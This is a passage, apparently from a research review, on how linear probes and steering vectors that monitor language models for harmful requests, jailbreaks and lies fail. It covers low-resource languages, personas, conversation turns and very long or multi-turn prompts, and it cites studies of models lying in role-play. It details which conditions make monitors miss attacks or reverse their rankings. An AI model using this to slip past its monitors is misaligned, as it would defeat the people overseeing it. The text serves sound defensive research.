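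When a probe transfers perfectly between languages, the negative examples therefore need a close look. Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, trained a deception probe on English examples from Qwen2.5-1.5B and got an AUROC of 1.000 in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German. The result held after padding the honest prompts to the length of the deceptive ones. But the examples were facts about capital cities, and the model lied because a role-play instruction told it to. A probe that detects the role-play instruction in any language would score equally well. Nyoma also tested probes on lies elicited by a bluffing game, but only for transfer between models, not between languages.

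### Lost information or a different direction

Balani and Panda conclude that the representation of harmfulness itself degrades in low-resource languages. Their experiment can't establish this, because they never trained a probe on the other languages. A low score from a fixed English probe could equally mean that Amharic activations separate the classes along a different direction.

Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) reached a more optimistic conclusion in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*. They tested three models in 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages but only 43.9% in low-resource ones. The researchers computed a difference-in-means direction from ten high-resource languages and tested it on the others. Its AUROC was above 0.85 in most languages, even where the model rarely refused.

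Harmful prompts in low-resource languages scored lower on average, so thresholds from high-resource languages often missed them. One or two labelled examples per class in the new language were often enough to set a better threshold. With so few examples, adjusting the old direction's threshold usually worked better than computing a new direction, although the new directions improved with more labels.

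Some of the benefit of adapting a classifier to one language carries over to others. When Aziz and colleagues added examples from one low-resource language to the training data of a ten-dimensional classifier for Gemma-2-9B, its average F1 was 0.912 on that language and 0.908 on other low-resource languages. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 0.804 and 0.628, so a developer can't assume that adding examples from one language will be enough for the others.

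The harmless prompts in this study were plainly harmless, and Balani and Panda argue that the high AUROCs may reflect this. The objection is fair because a direction that detects only the style of a request could also benefit from a better threshold. But the probes were also built differently across the studies. Aziz and colleagues pooled ten languages, which tends to cancel features specific to any one of them, as averaging over an orbit does. Nobody seems to have tested a pooled direction on hard prompts in Amharic or Swahili. Such a test would show how much of the disagreement comes from the prompts and how much from the probe.

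The source language also matters for refusal. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) found that refusal directions transfer well among languages that safety training covers, but directions extracted from other languages transfer poorly.

### Training on several languages

If a probe trained only on English relies on features of English, adding other languages to its training data should help. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Latent Safety Probes*, as part of a large audit. They retrained harmfulness probes on ten languages, with 3,000 positive and 3,000 negative examples in each. They then compared these probes with English-only ones on code-switched requests, which mix English with another language.

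| Model | English-only probe | Ten-language probe | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.488 | 0.483 | −0.005 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.546 | 0.518 | −0.028 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.461 | 0.494 | +0.033 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.516 | 0.491 | −0.025 |

The mean AUROC changed by −0.006. Mistral improved in nine of the ten languages, while the other three families got slightly worse overall. In a check on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the score also barely changed (0.489 to 0.494).

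These changes are about as large as chance would produce. With 1,000 requests per model, half of them positive, the standard error of an AUROC near 0.5 is about 0.018. For a single language, with 100 requests, it is about 0.058.

More importantly, the probes performed close to chance before and after retraining, even on the English items, so something other than language must be at fault. One possible cause is the labels, which came from a guard model, Llama-Guard. The audit warns elsewhere that recognising a harmful request is different from predicting an unsafe response. Its probes reached about 0.98 at recognising harmful requests under various evaluation framings. If the code-switching labels mostly reflect something that harmfulness probes don't detect, adding languages could not have helped.

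Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *One Jailbreak, Many Tongues*, got much better results with a multilingual detector of jailbreaks, prompts that try to get around a model's safety training. They started with 540 English prompts and built the training set in three steps:

1. A language model translated each prompt into ten low-resource languages, three times per language, and then back into English.
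2. A filter removed translations whose English version no longer matched the original.
3. A second filter checked that the prompt still did its job. A harmless prompt had to produce a similar answer, and a jailbreak had to go on producing a harmful one.

They then fine-tuned DeBERTa, a small text model, with a loss that combined ordinary classification with a contrastive term. For a prompt i and another prompt p of the same class, the contrastive term is

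−log(exp(s_ip/τ) / ∑ exp(s_ij/τ))

where s is the cosine similarity of two representations, τ is a constant, and the sum runs over all the other prompts j in the batch. Minimising it pulls together prompts of the same class, whatever their language, and pushes the classes apart.

Jiang and colleagues tested generalization to new languages by leaving one language out of training at a time. The average F1 on the left-out language was 0.971. Burmese was lowest at 0.877, and every other language scored at least 0.966. When six languages were left out at once, F1 stayed above 0.95. Each language had only 60 test prompts, so one missed jailbreak lowered recall by more than three percentage points.

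Most of the benefit seems to come from the translated data rather than the contrastive term. DeBERTa fine-tuned on the same translations without that term scored 0.968. The full method's headline score was 0.985, but it averaged 0.973 over five runs, with a standard deviation of 0.007. Unfiltered translations gave 0.967, so the filters may not have mattered much either. Without any translations, the full method caught only 10.6% of jailbreaks across the test languages.

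Jiang and colleagues also tried a version that used the task symmetry more directly, treating only translations of the same prompt as matching. It caught every jailbreak but raised many more false alarms. The loss also pushed apart different prompts of the same class, which makes classification harder, so this result is at most weak evidence against translation invariance.

The audit and the detector differ in almost every respect that could affect the result:

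| | Li and colleagues | Jiang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What training changes | A probe on fixed activations | A whole text classifier |
| Test text | English mixed with another language | Full translations, checked by hand |
| Source of labels | Llama-Guard | The original English prompt |
| Languages in the test | All in the training data | One or more left out |
| Performance before adding languages | Near chance, even in English | Poor in most low-resource languages |

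The detector learns its own representations, so its success is weak evidence about whether translation acts as a symmetry of a monitored model's activations. Jailbreaks may also have a recognisable structure, such as a long role-play set-up, that survives translation.

### Translating the question instead of the text

In *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) translated the question put to the model, using English, Italian, Spanish and Chinese versions. They asked two models which language a sentence was written in, and trained linear probes to predict each model's answer from its activation for the sentence alone. For Gemma-2-2B, the probes' F1 fell by 12.5 points on average when the question was in Spanish or Italian. For Llama-3.1-8B, only Italian changed F1, lowering it by 6.7 points.

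The model computed the activations in this experiment without the question in its input, so they did not change with the question's language. Only the answers that the probe had to predict changed. The drop therefore shows that the model's answers were harder to predict from the sentence, not necessarily that the activations contained less information. Developers who use a language model to label their training data could get different labels, and so a different probe, if they translate the labelling instructions.

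### Telling the explanations apart

To check whether low scores came from poor translation, the most obvious explanation, Balani and Panda translated the prompts back into English and measured their overlap with the originals in short sequences of characters. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese had nearly the same overlap (about 68 out of 100), but on Qwen their AUROCs fell by 0.208, 0.039 and 0.019 from the easy prompts to the hard ones.

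Overlap is a weak check on XSTest, however, because one word can decide whether a prompt is harmful. If a translator chooses a verb for "kill" that applies only to living things, the request about a laptop may become strange or alarming even though most of its characters still match after back-translation. Still, translation errors would have to be very common to fully explain the low scores. By the earlier formula for reversed labels, a perfect probe would score as low as the Qwen probe did only if about 21% of the Swahili prompts and 44% of the Amharic ones had the wrong label.

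*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) usefully compares literal translations with culturally adapted ones, using an English probe trained on neither. But adaptation can change what a request means, so speakers of the language need to label both versions.

A model may also understand the language poorly. One sign is that its tokenizer splits words into many small pieces. Qwen needed 8.19 tokens in Telugu for each word of the English original, compared with 1.07 in Mandarin. AUROC tended to fall more in languages that needed more tokens. But on Qwen it fell by only 0.069 in Hindi, compared with 0.416 in Amharic, even though Hindi needed slightly more tokens. After Balani and Panda adjusted for both translation quality and token count, the link between a language's resources and its drop in AUROC was no longer statistically significant. With only nine languages,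 they could not separate the two influences.

The third possibility is that the model understands the request but represents harm partly through language-specific features. An English probe would then do badly, while a probe trained in the other language would do well. Haller and colleagues refitted truth probes on translated statements but did not compare them with a fixed English probe.

Different base rates also change how useful a monitor's alarms are. If a monitor catches 80% of harmful requests and flags 1% of harmless ones, about 45% of its alarms are correct when one request in 100 is harmful, but only 7% when one in 1,000 is. Base rates cannot explain the losses in Balani and Panda's results, because AUROC does not depend on the share of requests that are harmful.

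Base rates can also cause errors if we remove the offset t_ℓ by subtracting each language's average activation. Suppose half of the English training examples are harmful but only 5% of Swahili traffic is. Let D be the gap between the average scores of harmful and harmless requests. After subtraction, harmless requests score −0.5D on average in English and −0.05D in Swahili. With the threshold at 0, the monitor would flag nearly half of the harmless Swahili requests if their scores were spread evenly around their average.

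One experiment could distinguish between most of these explanations. It would use the same proportion of hard prompts in every language and compare machine translations with translations by native speakers. Other native speakers would label the translations without seeing the English. The developer would then test the English probe and a probe trained in the target language, keeping all versions of a prompt together in either the training set or the test set. The developer would also ask the model simple questions about each request, such as whether it concerns a person or a computer program.

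| Explanation | English probe | Probe trained in the target language | Further sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor translation | Low AUROC | Low AUROC | Both improve with native speakers' translations |
| Weak understanding | Low AUROC | Low AUROC | The model also fails the simple questions |
| Language-specific features | Low AUROC | High AUROC | The model answers the simple questions correctly |
| Offset in the scores | High AUROC, wrong threshold | High AUROC | A few labelled examples repair the threshold |
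| Different base rates | Same AUROC | Same AUROC | The share of correct alarms changes with the traffic |

If language-specific features are the cause, the developer could try to convert the English probe with a matrix estimated from pairs of translated sentences, as with the renamed Othello games. This requires no safety labels, but for Qwen2.5-7B a least-squares fit would need more than 3,584 pairs, about eight times as many as Balani and Panda had in either version of their test.

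## Tests that swap roles, personas and conversation turns

Translation replaces nearly every word of a message. A developer can also leave the words almost as they are and change who does what in a sentence, who says it, which character the model is playing, or when it comes up in the conversation. How a probe should respond depends on the property it reads:

| Change | What should stay fixed | What may change |
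|---|---|---|
| Exchange subject and object | Whether anyone deceived anyone | Who deceived whom |
| Exchange user and assistant | Whether a statement is true | Who made it, and so whether the model lied |
| Change the persona, keep the answer | Whether the answer is true | Whether the answer suits the persona |
| Move a passage to another turn | Whether the passage is true or harmful in itself | Whether its author is the current speaker |

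For example, if a false statement moves from the user's turn to the assistant's, a truth probe should give it the same score, but a detector of the model's own lies should start flagging it.

### Subject and object

"The clerk deceived the manager" and "The manager deceived the clerk" contain the same words, so an activation can represent who deceived whom only if it ties each person to a grammatical role.

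Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, studied this with sentences such as "the actor will see the chef", built from 77 occupations and five verbs. They approximated the activation for each sentence by

h ≈ W(f_actor ⊗ r_subject + f_see ⊗ r_verb + f_chef ⊗ r_object) + b

where f is a vector for a word, r is a vector for a role, and ⊗ multiplies every entry of one by every entry of the other. W is a linear map, the same for all sentences. The tensor product probes for Othello used the same construction, with squares as the roles. The formula explained more than 90% of the variance in three text-embedding models, and more than 60% in three language models at the full stop.

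Zhang and McCoy also used the fitted formula to derive probes for the subject, verb and object. These were about as accurate as probes trained in the usual way, although the subject and object probes used the same word vectors.

The formula predicts what happens when the actor and the chef change places. Subtracting the new activation from the old one leaves

h − h′ ≈ W((f_actor − f_chef) ⊗ (r_subject − r_object))

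A probe that detects whether anyone saw anyone should score this difference as zero for every pair of occupations. Seventy-seven occupations have at most 76 independent differences, so swapped copies of these sentences can constrain at most 76 of the thousands of directions in an activation. A probe that detects who saw whom has to use some of those directions.

Zhang and McCoy did not test this prediction. Their experiments replaced one occupation with another but never swapped the two, and the language models' activations also contain a lot that the formula leaves out. A test of a monitor should also include passive sentences. "The manager was deceived by the clerk" reverses the order of the nouns in "The clerk deceived the manager" without changing who deceived whom, so it exposes a probe that relies on word order.

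### User and assistant

As of December 2026, no published study seems to have swapped the user's and the assistant's text and compared a safety monitor's scores before and after. The closest result found is in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026), which used truth probes to study models playing historical figures. Moving the statements from the user's turn to the assistant's turn did not significantly change the results.

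However, they report differences between groups of statements rather than raw scores, because the chat format shifts all the scores. Like the offset between languages, this shift could make a monitor's alarm threshold wrong without changing its ranking.

Swapping the user and assistant is also only an approximate symmetry. "Tell me how to pick this lock" is a normal request from the user but an odd thing for the assistant to say. A test would need passages that make sense from either speaker, such as statements of fact or descriptions of other people.

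Researchers who train probes to detect a message's role have found ways to keep its content from revealing that role. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) presents the same web document as a system, user, assistant or tool message. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (2026) fills conversations with nearly random tokens and randomises the order of the turns. But changing a message's label may not change who the model represents as the speaker. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found that probes trained on role tags alone followed a text's style more than its tag.

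### The same answers under another persona

Researchers have tested persona changes far more thoroughly. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski and colleagues asked whether lie detectors still work when a model plays a character who denies basic facts. They wrote short system prompts for 15 personas, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Harry Potter wizard. They then collected 1,486 yes-or-no questions on which a persona's beliefs conflict with reality, such as whether the 1969 Moon landing was staged.

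Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B each answered every question twice, once truthfully as a "helpful assistant" and once falsely in character. This gave 8,916 responses, which the first author checked by hand. The team then tested nine existing linear probes, which differ mainly in their training data.

A model that says the Earth is flat while playing a flat-earther is not obviously lying. Von Klinski and colleagues count the answer as a lie because it contradicts what the model says by default, and because the user sees the same falsehood whatever the reason. Under this definition, the label depends only on the answer, so it is exactly invariant to changes of persona. A monitor meant to catch only deliberate deception would need other labels, and might be right to give the same sentence a different score when the model is in character.

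In the first test, each answer followed the system prompt that had produced it. Most probes separated true from false answers fairly well, with AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94 on Llama. But every true answer followed the assistant prompt and every false one followed a persona prompt, so a probe could score well by detecting the prompt rather than whether the answer was true.

To remove this clue, the team used a shared-persona prefill. They placed both the true and the false answer after the same persona prompt, as if the model had just written them in character. For example, the conspiracy theorist's prompt precedes both the statement that the Moon landing was real and the statement that the government filmed it in Hollywood. A control did the same with the assistant prompt. The results for Llama were:

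| Probe's training data | Own prompts | Shared persona prompt | Shared assistant prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts after an honest or a dishonest instruction | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.819 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.991 |
| True and false statements in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.976 |
| Truthful and false replies in the same context | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.986 |
| The team's new probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 0.978 |

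The two shared-prompt columns contain the same answers and labels, so comparing them shows whether a probe stays consistent when the persona changes. The "Did you lie?" probe fails this test badly, ranking the answers almost perfectly after the assistant prompt and mostly in reverse after the persona prompt. The control also rules out the simplest explanation, that probes cannot handle text the model would not have written after that prompt. Half of the answers after the assistant prompt are also text of this kind, yet seven of the nine existing probes did better there than with the shared persona.

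A probe that had merely lost its clue would fall to about 0.5. To fall further, it must rely on something that points the wrong way, and obedience to the prompt is a good candidate. Let t be 1 for a true answer and −1 for a false one, let k be 1 if the answer does what the system prompt asks and −1 if it doesn't, and suppose that the score is

s = αt + βk

After the assistant prompt, the true answer is also the obedient one (k = t), so it scores 2(α + β) more than the false one. After the persona prompt, the true answer is disobedient (k = −t), so the gap is 2(α − β). With α = 1 and β = 2, the gap falls from 6 to −2, so the probe ranks every false answer above the true one after the persona prompt, even though its weight on truth (α) is positive.

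### Three tests of what the probes follow

Obedience is not the only cue that reverses. After a persona prompt, the false answer is also the more likely one and the one that matches the character's beliefs. Von Klinski and colleagues therefore built a separate test for each cue, in which the true answer is always on the wrong side of it:

- **Likelihood:** The prompt contains a quiz that awards a point for each false answer, with many examples of such answers. By the last question, the model finds the false answer more likely in every pair.
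- **Persona belief:** The system prompt describes a character, Nora, who privately thinks that 7 × 6 is 13. It adds that the reply may agree or disagree with her.
- **Compliance:** The system prompt demands a number in square brackets. The correct answer comes in round brackets, "(13)", and a wrong one follows the format, "[11]".

On Llama, every existing probe failed at least one test. Eight of the nine scored between 0.032 and 0.393 on compliance, so they tended to rate a wrong answer in the right brackets as more truthful than a correct answer in the wrong brackets. The ninth scored 0.956 on compliance but ranked answers in reverse on some of the other tests, scoring 0.000 on persona belief.

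The compliance test explains the persona results less well than expected. The probe trained on truthful and false replies in the same context had the lowest compliance score, 0.032, yet the shared persona barely reduced its performance. The probe trained on statements in chat format also had a poor compliance score (0.105) but a stable persona result. The model may represent using the wrong brackets and stepping out of character as different kinds of disobedience, even though both reverse k in the formula.

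The original responses give some support to likelihood as an explanation. In those responses, the true answer was more likely than its false counterpart in 83.1% of pairs, with each answer's likelihood measured after its own prompt. A probe could therefore have scored well in the first test partly by detecting how likely an answer was.

### Training on answers that disobey

The team's new probe uses logistic regression, like most of the others. In two thirds of its training data, the user asks for a fact and the assistant replies with a plain or negated statement about a simple fact. In the remaining third, the system prompt contains an instruction to give the wrong answer. For instance, the instruction is to always answer "No", and the user asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. The training set includes both replies, with "Yes" labelled honest and "No" labelled deceptive.

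In these forced-opposite examples, the true answer is the non-compliant one, which reverses the usual link between truth and compliance. As with the surface cue under negation, difference in means would cancel compliance completely only if reversed and ordinary examples were equally common. If a third of the data were reversed, and truth and compliance were equally strong in the activations, it would still give compliance a third as much weight as truth. Logistic regression is less sensitive to the proportion of reversed examples. When the classes are linearly separable and the penalty on large weights is small, it approaches the direction with the widest margin between the classes, which here depends only on truth.

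The new probe's AUROC on Llama was 0.980 when each answer followed its own prompt and 0.976 with the shared persona. It also scored 1.000 on all three of the team's tests. The team says it designed the training data around the cues in those tests, so the perfect scores are weak evidence. The persona result is better evidence because the training data contained no personas.

In an ablation, changing which token the probe reads improved the score with the shared persona more than adding forced-opposite examples did, but only those examples fixed compliance. With that persona, a probe trained on plain and negated statements without a chat format scored 0.607 when it read the last token of each statement and 0.898 when it read the token that marks the end of the turn. Adding the chat format changed this little (0.885). Adding forced-opposite examples then raised it to 0.975, even without the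 questions about chemical elements, and raised the compliance score from 0.105 to 1.000.

The failures were often worse on the Gemma models. A probe trained on instructions to be honest or untruthful fell from 0.982 to 0.201 on Gemma 3. The new probe's average was at least 0.900 on all three models, although it scored only 0.693 for the Harry Potter wizard on Gemma 3. Fictional characters were the hardest on every model, perhaps because books describe their worlds in such detail that the model's facts about those worlds are entangled with its facts about the real one.

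The "Did you lie?" probe on Gemma 4 is the most instructive failure. It scored 1.000, 1.000 and 0.990 on the three known cues (likelihood, persona belief and compliance) and 1.000 when each answer followed its own prompt, but only 0.171 with the shared persona. A developer who had checked only the known cues would have approved a probe that ranks most lies above the truth when the model adopts that persona. Von Klinski and colleagues conclude that other confounders probably remain.

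Sturgeon and colleagues also found that role-play leaves much of the truth signal in place. On a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1, fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B to play historical figures raised scores by only 0.05 for falsehoods those figures believed. Fine-tuning that made the model broadly misaligned raised scores by 0.28 for falsehoods about historical evils, such as denials of atrocities. However, the test statements were in the user's turn, so the model had not necessarily asserted them.

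### The same question later in a conversation

All of the persona tests consist of a single exchange. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, asked Gemma 3 27B the same questions at different points in longer conversations. For each question, they supplied both "Yes" and "No" as the reply and compared the probe's scores:

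margin = ∑ (score of the factual answer − score of the other answer)

A negative margin means the probe has the answers reversed. The team trained the probe on yes-or-no questions about general facts. They also included the same questions after a prompt declaring it "opposite day", with labels that still followed the facts, to stop the probe from merely predicting what the model would say. This resembles the forced-opposite training above.

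It did not prevent the reversal. In one scripted conversation, the model's lines gradually introduce claims about the spiritual power of chakras and end with a claim to be a god. The margin for general questions, such as whether sound travels through a vacuum, stayed roughly the same, but the margin for questions about chakras became negative. A conversation about the model's own consciousness had the same effect, although the correct answers there are more open to dispute.

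The model's answers also changed. Its accuracy on the chakra questions fell from 77.8% with no earlier conversation to 0% at the end of this one, while its accuracy on general facts was still 95%. A check that used only general facts would therefore have found no problem with either the model or the probe.

These changes can be fast. In a script where two copies of a model argue about whether they are conscious, the margin switched back and forth depending on which side the model was playing. Science-fiction stories had much less effect than conversations in which the model seemed to take a position. Lampinen and colleagues think the representations adapt to the role being played, which fits the persona results. They saw similar but weaker changes in a 12-billion-parameter version and little change in a 4-billion-parameter one.

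The new probe from the persona study still worked on the same 27-billion-parameter model, but the two results are hard to compare. Lampinen and colleagues read the "Yes" or "No" token, whereas the new probe reads the end of the turn and was tested on answers that followed a one-line persona prompt instead of a long conversation. Nobody seems to have tested it on the chakra conversation. That test would show whether its training also makes it robust to slower changes of role.

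### Turn parity in conversation

A model may store information about a speaker differently from one turn to the next, even when the facts and roles stay the same. Othello-GPT does this with "mine" and "theirs", which swap after every move. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) found a looser version of this pattern in conversations.

They had the user and the assistant take turns describing eight people, each with one of 15 traits, such as brave or organised. At the end of each sentence, a probe on Qwen3-32B had to name the trait of everyone described so far. A single linear classifier did this poorly, so they trained several, which they call slots, along with a router that decides how much each slot should count:

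trait scores = ∑ αₖWₖᵀh, with α = softmax(Rᵀh)

The sum runs over the slots k, and each person has a separate routing matrix R. Accuracy was 29.2% with one slot, 46.9% with two and 56.8% with five, compared with about 7% for guessing. The current person's traits were easy to read, but the average was lower because the traits of people mentioned long before often were not.

One slot held the person the speaker was describing, and another held the person described just before. In the team's main experiment, where only the user described people, the weights of these two slots were nearly uncorrelated (0.11). A probe trained on the current person would therefore detect almost nothing about that person one turn later, even though the information was still there.

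Another slot held characters that the current speaker had described in earlier turns. There was no fixed "user slot" or "assistant slot", so a probe trained to read the user's earlier character during user turns would pick up the assistant's earlier character during assistant turns.

As in Othello, the remedy may be labels that suit this arrangement, such as "said by the current speaker" and "said by the other speaker". *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar et al., 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has distinct representations for the emotion in the current speaker's turn and in the other speaker's, which would fit such labels.

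Evidence for the same-speaker slot is still limited. Bogdan and Lindsey found current and previous slots in every model they examined, but the additional slots differed between model families and were missing in a very small model. The clean pattern also did not hold when a turn described more than one person. The user's characters persisted somewhat longer than the assistant's, so the two speakers are not perfectly interchangeable.

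### A role direction that weakens

A role direction can also depend on the turn. In *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Qwen 3.5 9B reflect on 720 dialogues, once from the user's perspective and once from the assistant's. They used the difference in mean activations, user minus assistant, as a user-role direction.

They then had the model play the user in 100 conversations of 20 to 40 messages and measured its activations along this direction. The values declined as the conversations went on, even though the role stayed the same. This happened with all four kinds of prompt, whose averages ranged from −1.65 to −1.80. The prompt that described the user's demographics had the highest average, and its values also declined more steeply.

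A monitor with a fixed threshold along this direction would classify the same role differently early and late in a conversation. That would not necessarily be an error, because the model wrote the user's messages itself and may have slipped back into sounding like an assistant. In another experiment, values along the direction correlated positively with how closely messages resembled those of real users (0.43, or 0.31 after adjusting for length). Jeong and colleagues would have to place the same message at several points in a conversation to separate a change in behaviour from an effect of position.

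### Google's multi-turn and long-context tests

Google's work on probes for Gemini shows how much such shifts can matter in practice. Kramár and colleagues trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These are the shares of attacks that four of the probes missed:

| Probe | Short prompts | Multi-turn conversations | Very long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, averaged over all tokens | 13.69% | 63.32% | 99.13% |
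| Attention probe | 9.98% | 35.91% | 87.88% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.40% | 29.34% | 1.34% |
| Selected probe | 8.58% | 26.25% | 3.03% |

The long prompts come closest to a task symmetry. The team took short harmful requests and surrounded them with whole code repositories, placing the request at the start, at the end or just before the last repository. The extra code does not make the request less harmful, but it makes the average token score nearly useless for detecting it. Suppose an attack takes up 100 tokens that score 5 each, and all other tokens score −1. In a 200-token prompt, the average is 2. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, it is about −0.999, almost the same as the −1 it would be with no attack.

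An attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, has a milder form of the same problem. The selected probe instead computes a weighted average over every stretch of ten tokens and keeps the highest:

score = max over t of (∑ αⱼvⱼ / ∑ αⱼ), with j running from t − 9 to t

where vⱼ is the score of token j and αⱼ is its weight. (The full probe has ten such heads.) In the example, the score is 5 however much code surrounds the attack. None of the probe's training prompts were long, so the way it combines scores supplied an invariance that its data did not.

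Taking a maximum can cause false positives on long harmless prompts, because they offer many more chances for a high score. The selected probe wrongly flagged 1.23% of these prompts, but another design, which used the highest-scoring token for each of 20 heads, flagged 82.14%. Training on long prompts partly avoids this problem, but it cost 22 times as much because the activations did not fit in the accelerators' memory.

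The multi-turn attacks start with harmless or ambiguous questions and become malicious over several turns, so no single passage keeps its label when moved. Every probe's training data included multi-turn conversations, but the selected probe still missed about a quarter of these attacks. Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to act as a monitor, missed 13.51%. One linear probe, which used the highest moving average as its score, missed only 5.41% but flagged 75.41% of harmless multi-turn conversations about cybersecurity.

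All of these figures depend on the single threshold that Kramár and colleagues chose for each probe using short prompts, so some of the misses may occur because scores shift in long prompts. The long prompts also contained different harmful requests from the short ones. A follow-up test could insert the same requests at several depths of the same harmless prompts and record the scores as well as the alarms. This would show how much of the loss a new threshold could recover.

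## Symmetry and steering vectors

Researchers can also use a direction found by difference in means as a steering vector, for example to make a model refuse more requests. Steering vectors come from the same kind of contrasting examples as probes, so they can pick up the same irrelevant cues. When a steering vector includes such a cue, applying it changes the model's computation, whereas a cue in a probe only affects the probe's output.

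A common recipe, contrastive activation addition, uses multiple-choice questions:

1. Write questions with two options, (A) and (B), one of which shows the behaviour.
2. Run the model on each question followed by "A" and again followed by "B", and record the activation at that letter in a chosen layer.
3. Subtract the activation for the other answer from the activation for the wanted one. The average over all questions is the steering vector v.
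4. To steer, add λv to the model's activation at the same layer, where λ sets the strength.

Suppose activations have one coordinate for the behaviour (1 if the chosen answer shows it, −1 if not) and one for the letter (3 for A, −3 for B). If the answer showing the behaviour is always A, those answers average (1, 3) and the others average (−1, −3), so the difference is v = (2, 6). Adding v mostly pushes the model to say "A", even on questions where B shows the behaviour.

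Adding a copy of every question with the two options exchanged removes the letter component from the average difference. In the copies, wanted answers average (1, −3) and the others average (−1, 3), a difference of (2, −6). The average difference over both versions is v = (2, 0). Exchanging the options in a random half of the questions instead takes less computation but is less exact. With n questions, this typically leaves a letter component of about 6/√n, or 0.6 for 100 questions.

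### Biases that remain after balancing

In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) balanced their data in this way and still found a bias. They built steering vectors for 40 datasets, covering traits such as power-seeking and willingness to change goals, on two older chat models (Llama-2-7B and Qwen-1.5-14B). For each question, they measured the gap between the model's logits (its raw scores) for the wanted and unwanted answer letters at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. They called the slope of the line through these points steerability.

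Steerability varied widely between questions in every dataset. In several datasets, almost half of the questions had a negative slope, so the vector pushed the model away from the behaviour. The letter of the wanted answer and whether that answer was "Yes" or "No" often predicted the slope. The models were generally easier to steer towards "Yes", but which letter was easier to steer towards depended on the dataset. These two cues explained much of the variation in some datasets but left most of it unexplained in others.

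This steerability bias changes how far the gap moves when a developer adds the steering vector, so adding a constant doesn't correct it. A constant can correct a model's ordinary preference for a letter, which changes the gap before steering.

A short calculation shows how the bias can survive balancing. Let g₁ be the gradient of (logit of A − logit of B) with respect to the steered activation when A is the wanted answer, and g₂ the gradient of the same quantity after the options change places. For a small push along v, the slopes towards the wanted answer are

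s_A = v·g₁ and s_B = −v·g₂

so they differ by v·(g₁ + g₂). Balancing removes the letter from the average activations, but the gradients depend on what the later layers do with an activation. Take v = (2, 0) from the example. If the first entries of g₁ and g₂ are 1.5 and −0.5, the slopes are 3 and 1. If they are 1.5 and 0.5, the slopes are 3 and −1, and the balanced vector steers half of the questions the wrong way.

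The matrix R(g) from the earlier calculations gives the same result. If exchanging the options multiplies every activation by R, a vector v averaged over both orders satisfies Rv = v. Even then, the response is symmetric only if the later layers respond to h and Rh in matching ways, and no choice of training data for v can guarantee that.

Across datasets, steerability under the original prompts correlated with steerability under prompts that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour (rank correlation 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen). Vectors transferred less well when the unsteered model behaved differently under the two prompts. Tan and colleagues note that this is a problem because developers usually want to steer a model towards something it doesn't normally do. Directions also depend on the prompts that define them, and refusal directions transfer unevenly between languages, so a symmetric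 response to one set of prompts may not carry over to another.

### A vector that captured a label

Balancing is difficult when a model almost always gives the same answer. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (Yuan and Vlachos, August 2026) studied a small Llama model that judged whether one statement follows from another or contradicts it. The model answered "entailment" to nearly everything and recognised none of 4,957 contradictions.

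Subtracting the average activation of failures from that of successes produced a steering vector. Since the successes ended in "contradiction" and the failures in "entailment", the vector mostly captured the difference between the two words. It raised accuracy to 100% when applied only to contradictions. But on 500 questions whose answer was "entailment", it lowered accuracy from 99.6% to 40.4%, with 298 answers now wrongly "contradiction".

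Other tests suggest that the vector changed the answer and not the reasoning. Steering only the final label worked as well as steering the whole response, while steering only the written reasoning that preceded the label recovered no contradictions. On three other reasoning tasks, adding a constant to the logits of the label words gave the same accuracy as the vector. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) similarly reports that vectors trained at a model's last layer mainly made certain opening words more likely, and that simply starting the response with those words gave about three quarters of the improvement.

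The drop to 40.4% may partly reflect Yuan and Vlachos's choice of 1.5 as the steering strength. They write that no strength recovered contradictions without harming entailments, but one of their tables lists 100% accuracy at strengths from 0.25 to 1. If the table is right, the model may have ranked the questions correctly and needed only a different threshold, which a constant push towards one label can supply.

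They name three possible repairs, but report no results for any of them:

- **Class balancing:** Include successes and failures for both labels, so that the label cancels. This would need cases where the model wrongly answers "contradiction", and it did so on only 2 of the 500 entailment questions before steering.
- **Projection:** Remove the part of the vector that directly changes the label words' logits.
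- **Label swapping:** Exchange the labels in the prompts, so that each word stands for both meanings equally often.

They tested only one alternative, using the first principal component instead of a difference in means. Accuracy on the entailment questions still fell to 44.2%.

### Changing the labels while the vector stays fixed

In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) provide evidence about projection and label swapping from an experiment on multiple-choice labels. They used a collection of social norms in which the same behaviour can be taboo, normal or expected depending on context. For example, cooking on a boat is taboo for the ship's engineer but expected of the chef. They built vectors from prompts in which A meant taboo, B normal and C expected, then kept the vectors fixed and reassigned the letters.

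If a vector towards "expected" carries the meaning, it should favour whichever letter now stands for "expected". If it carries the letter, it should still favour C. The averages over four models and three pairs of labels were:

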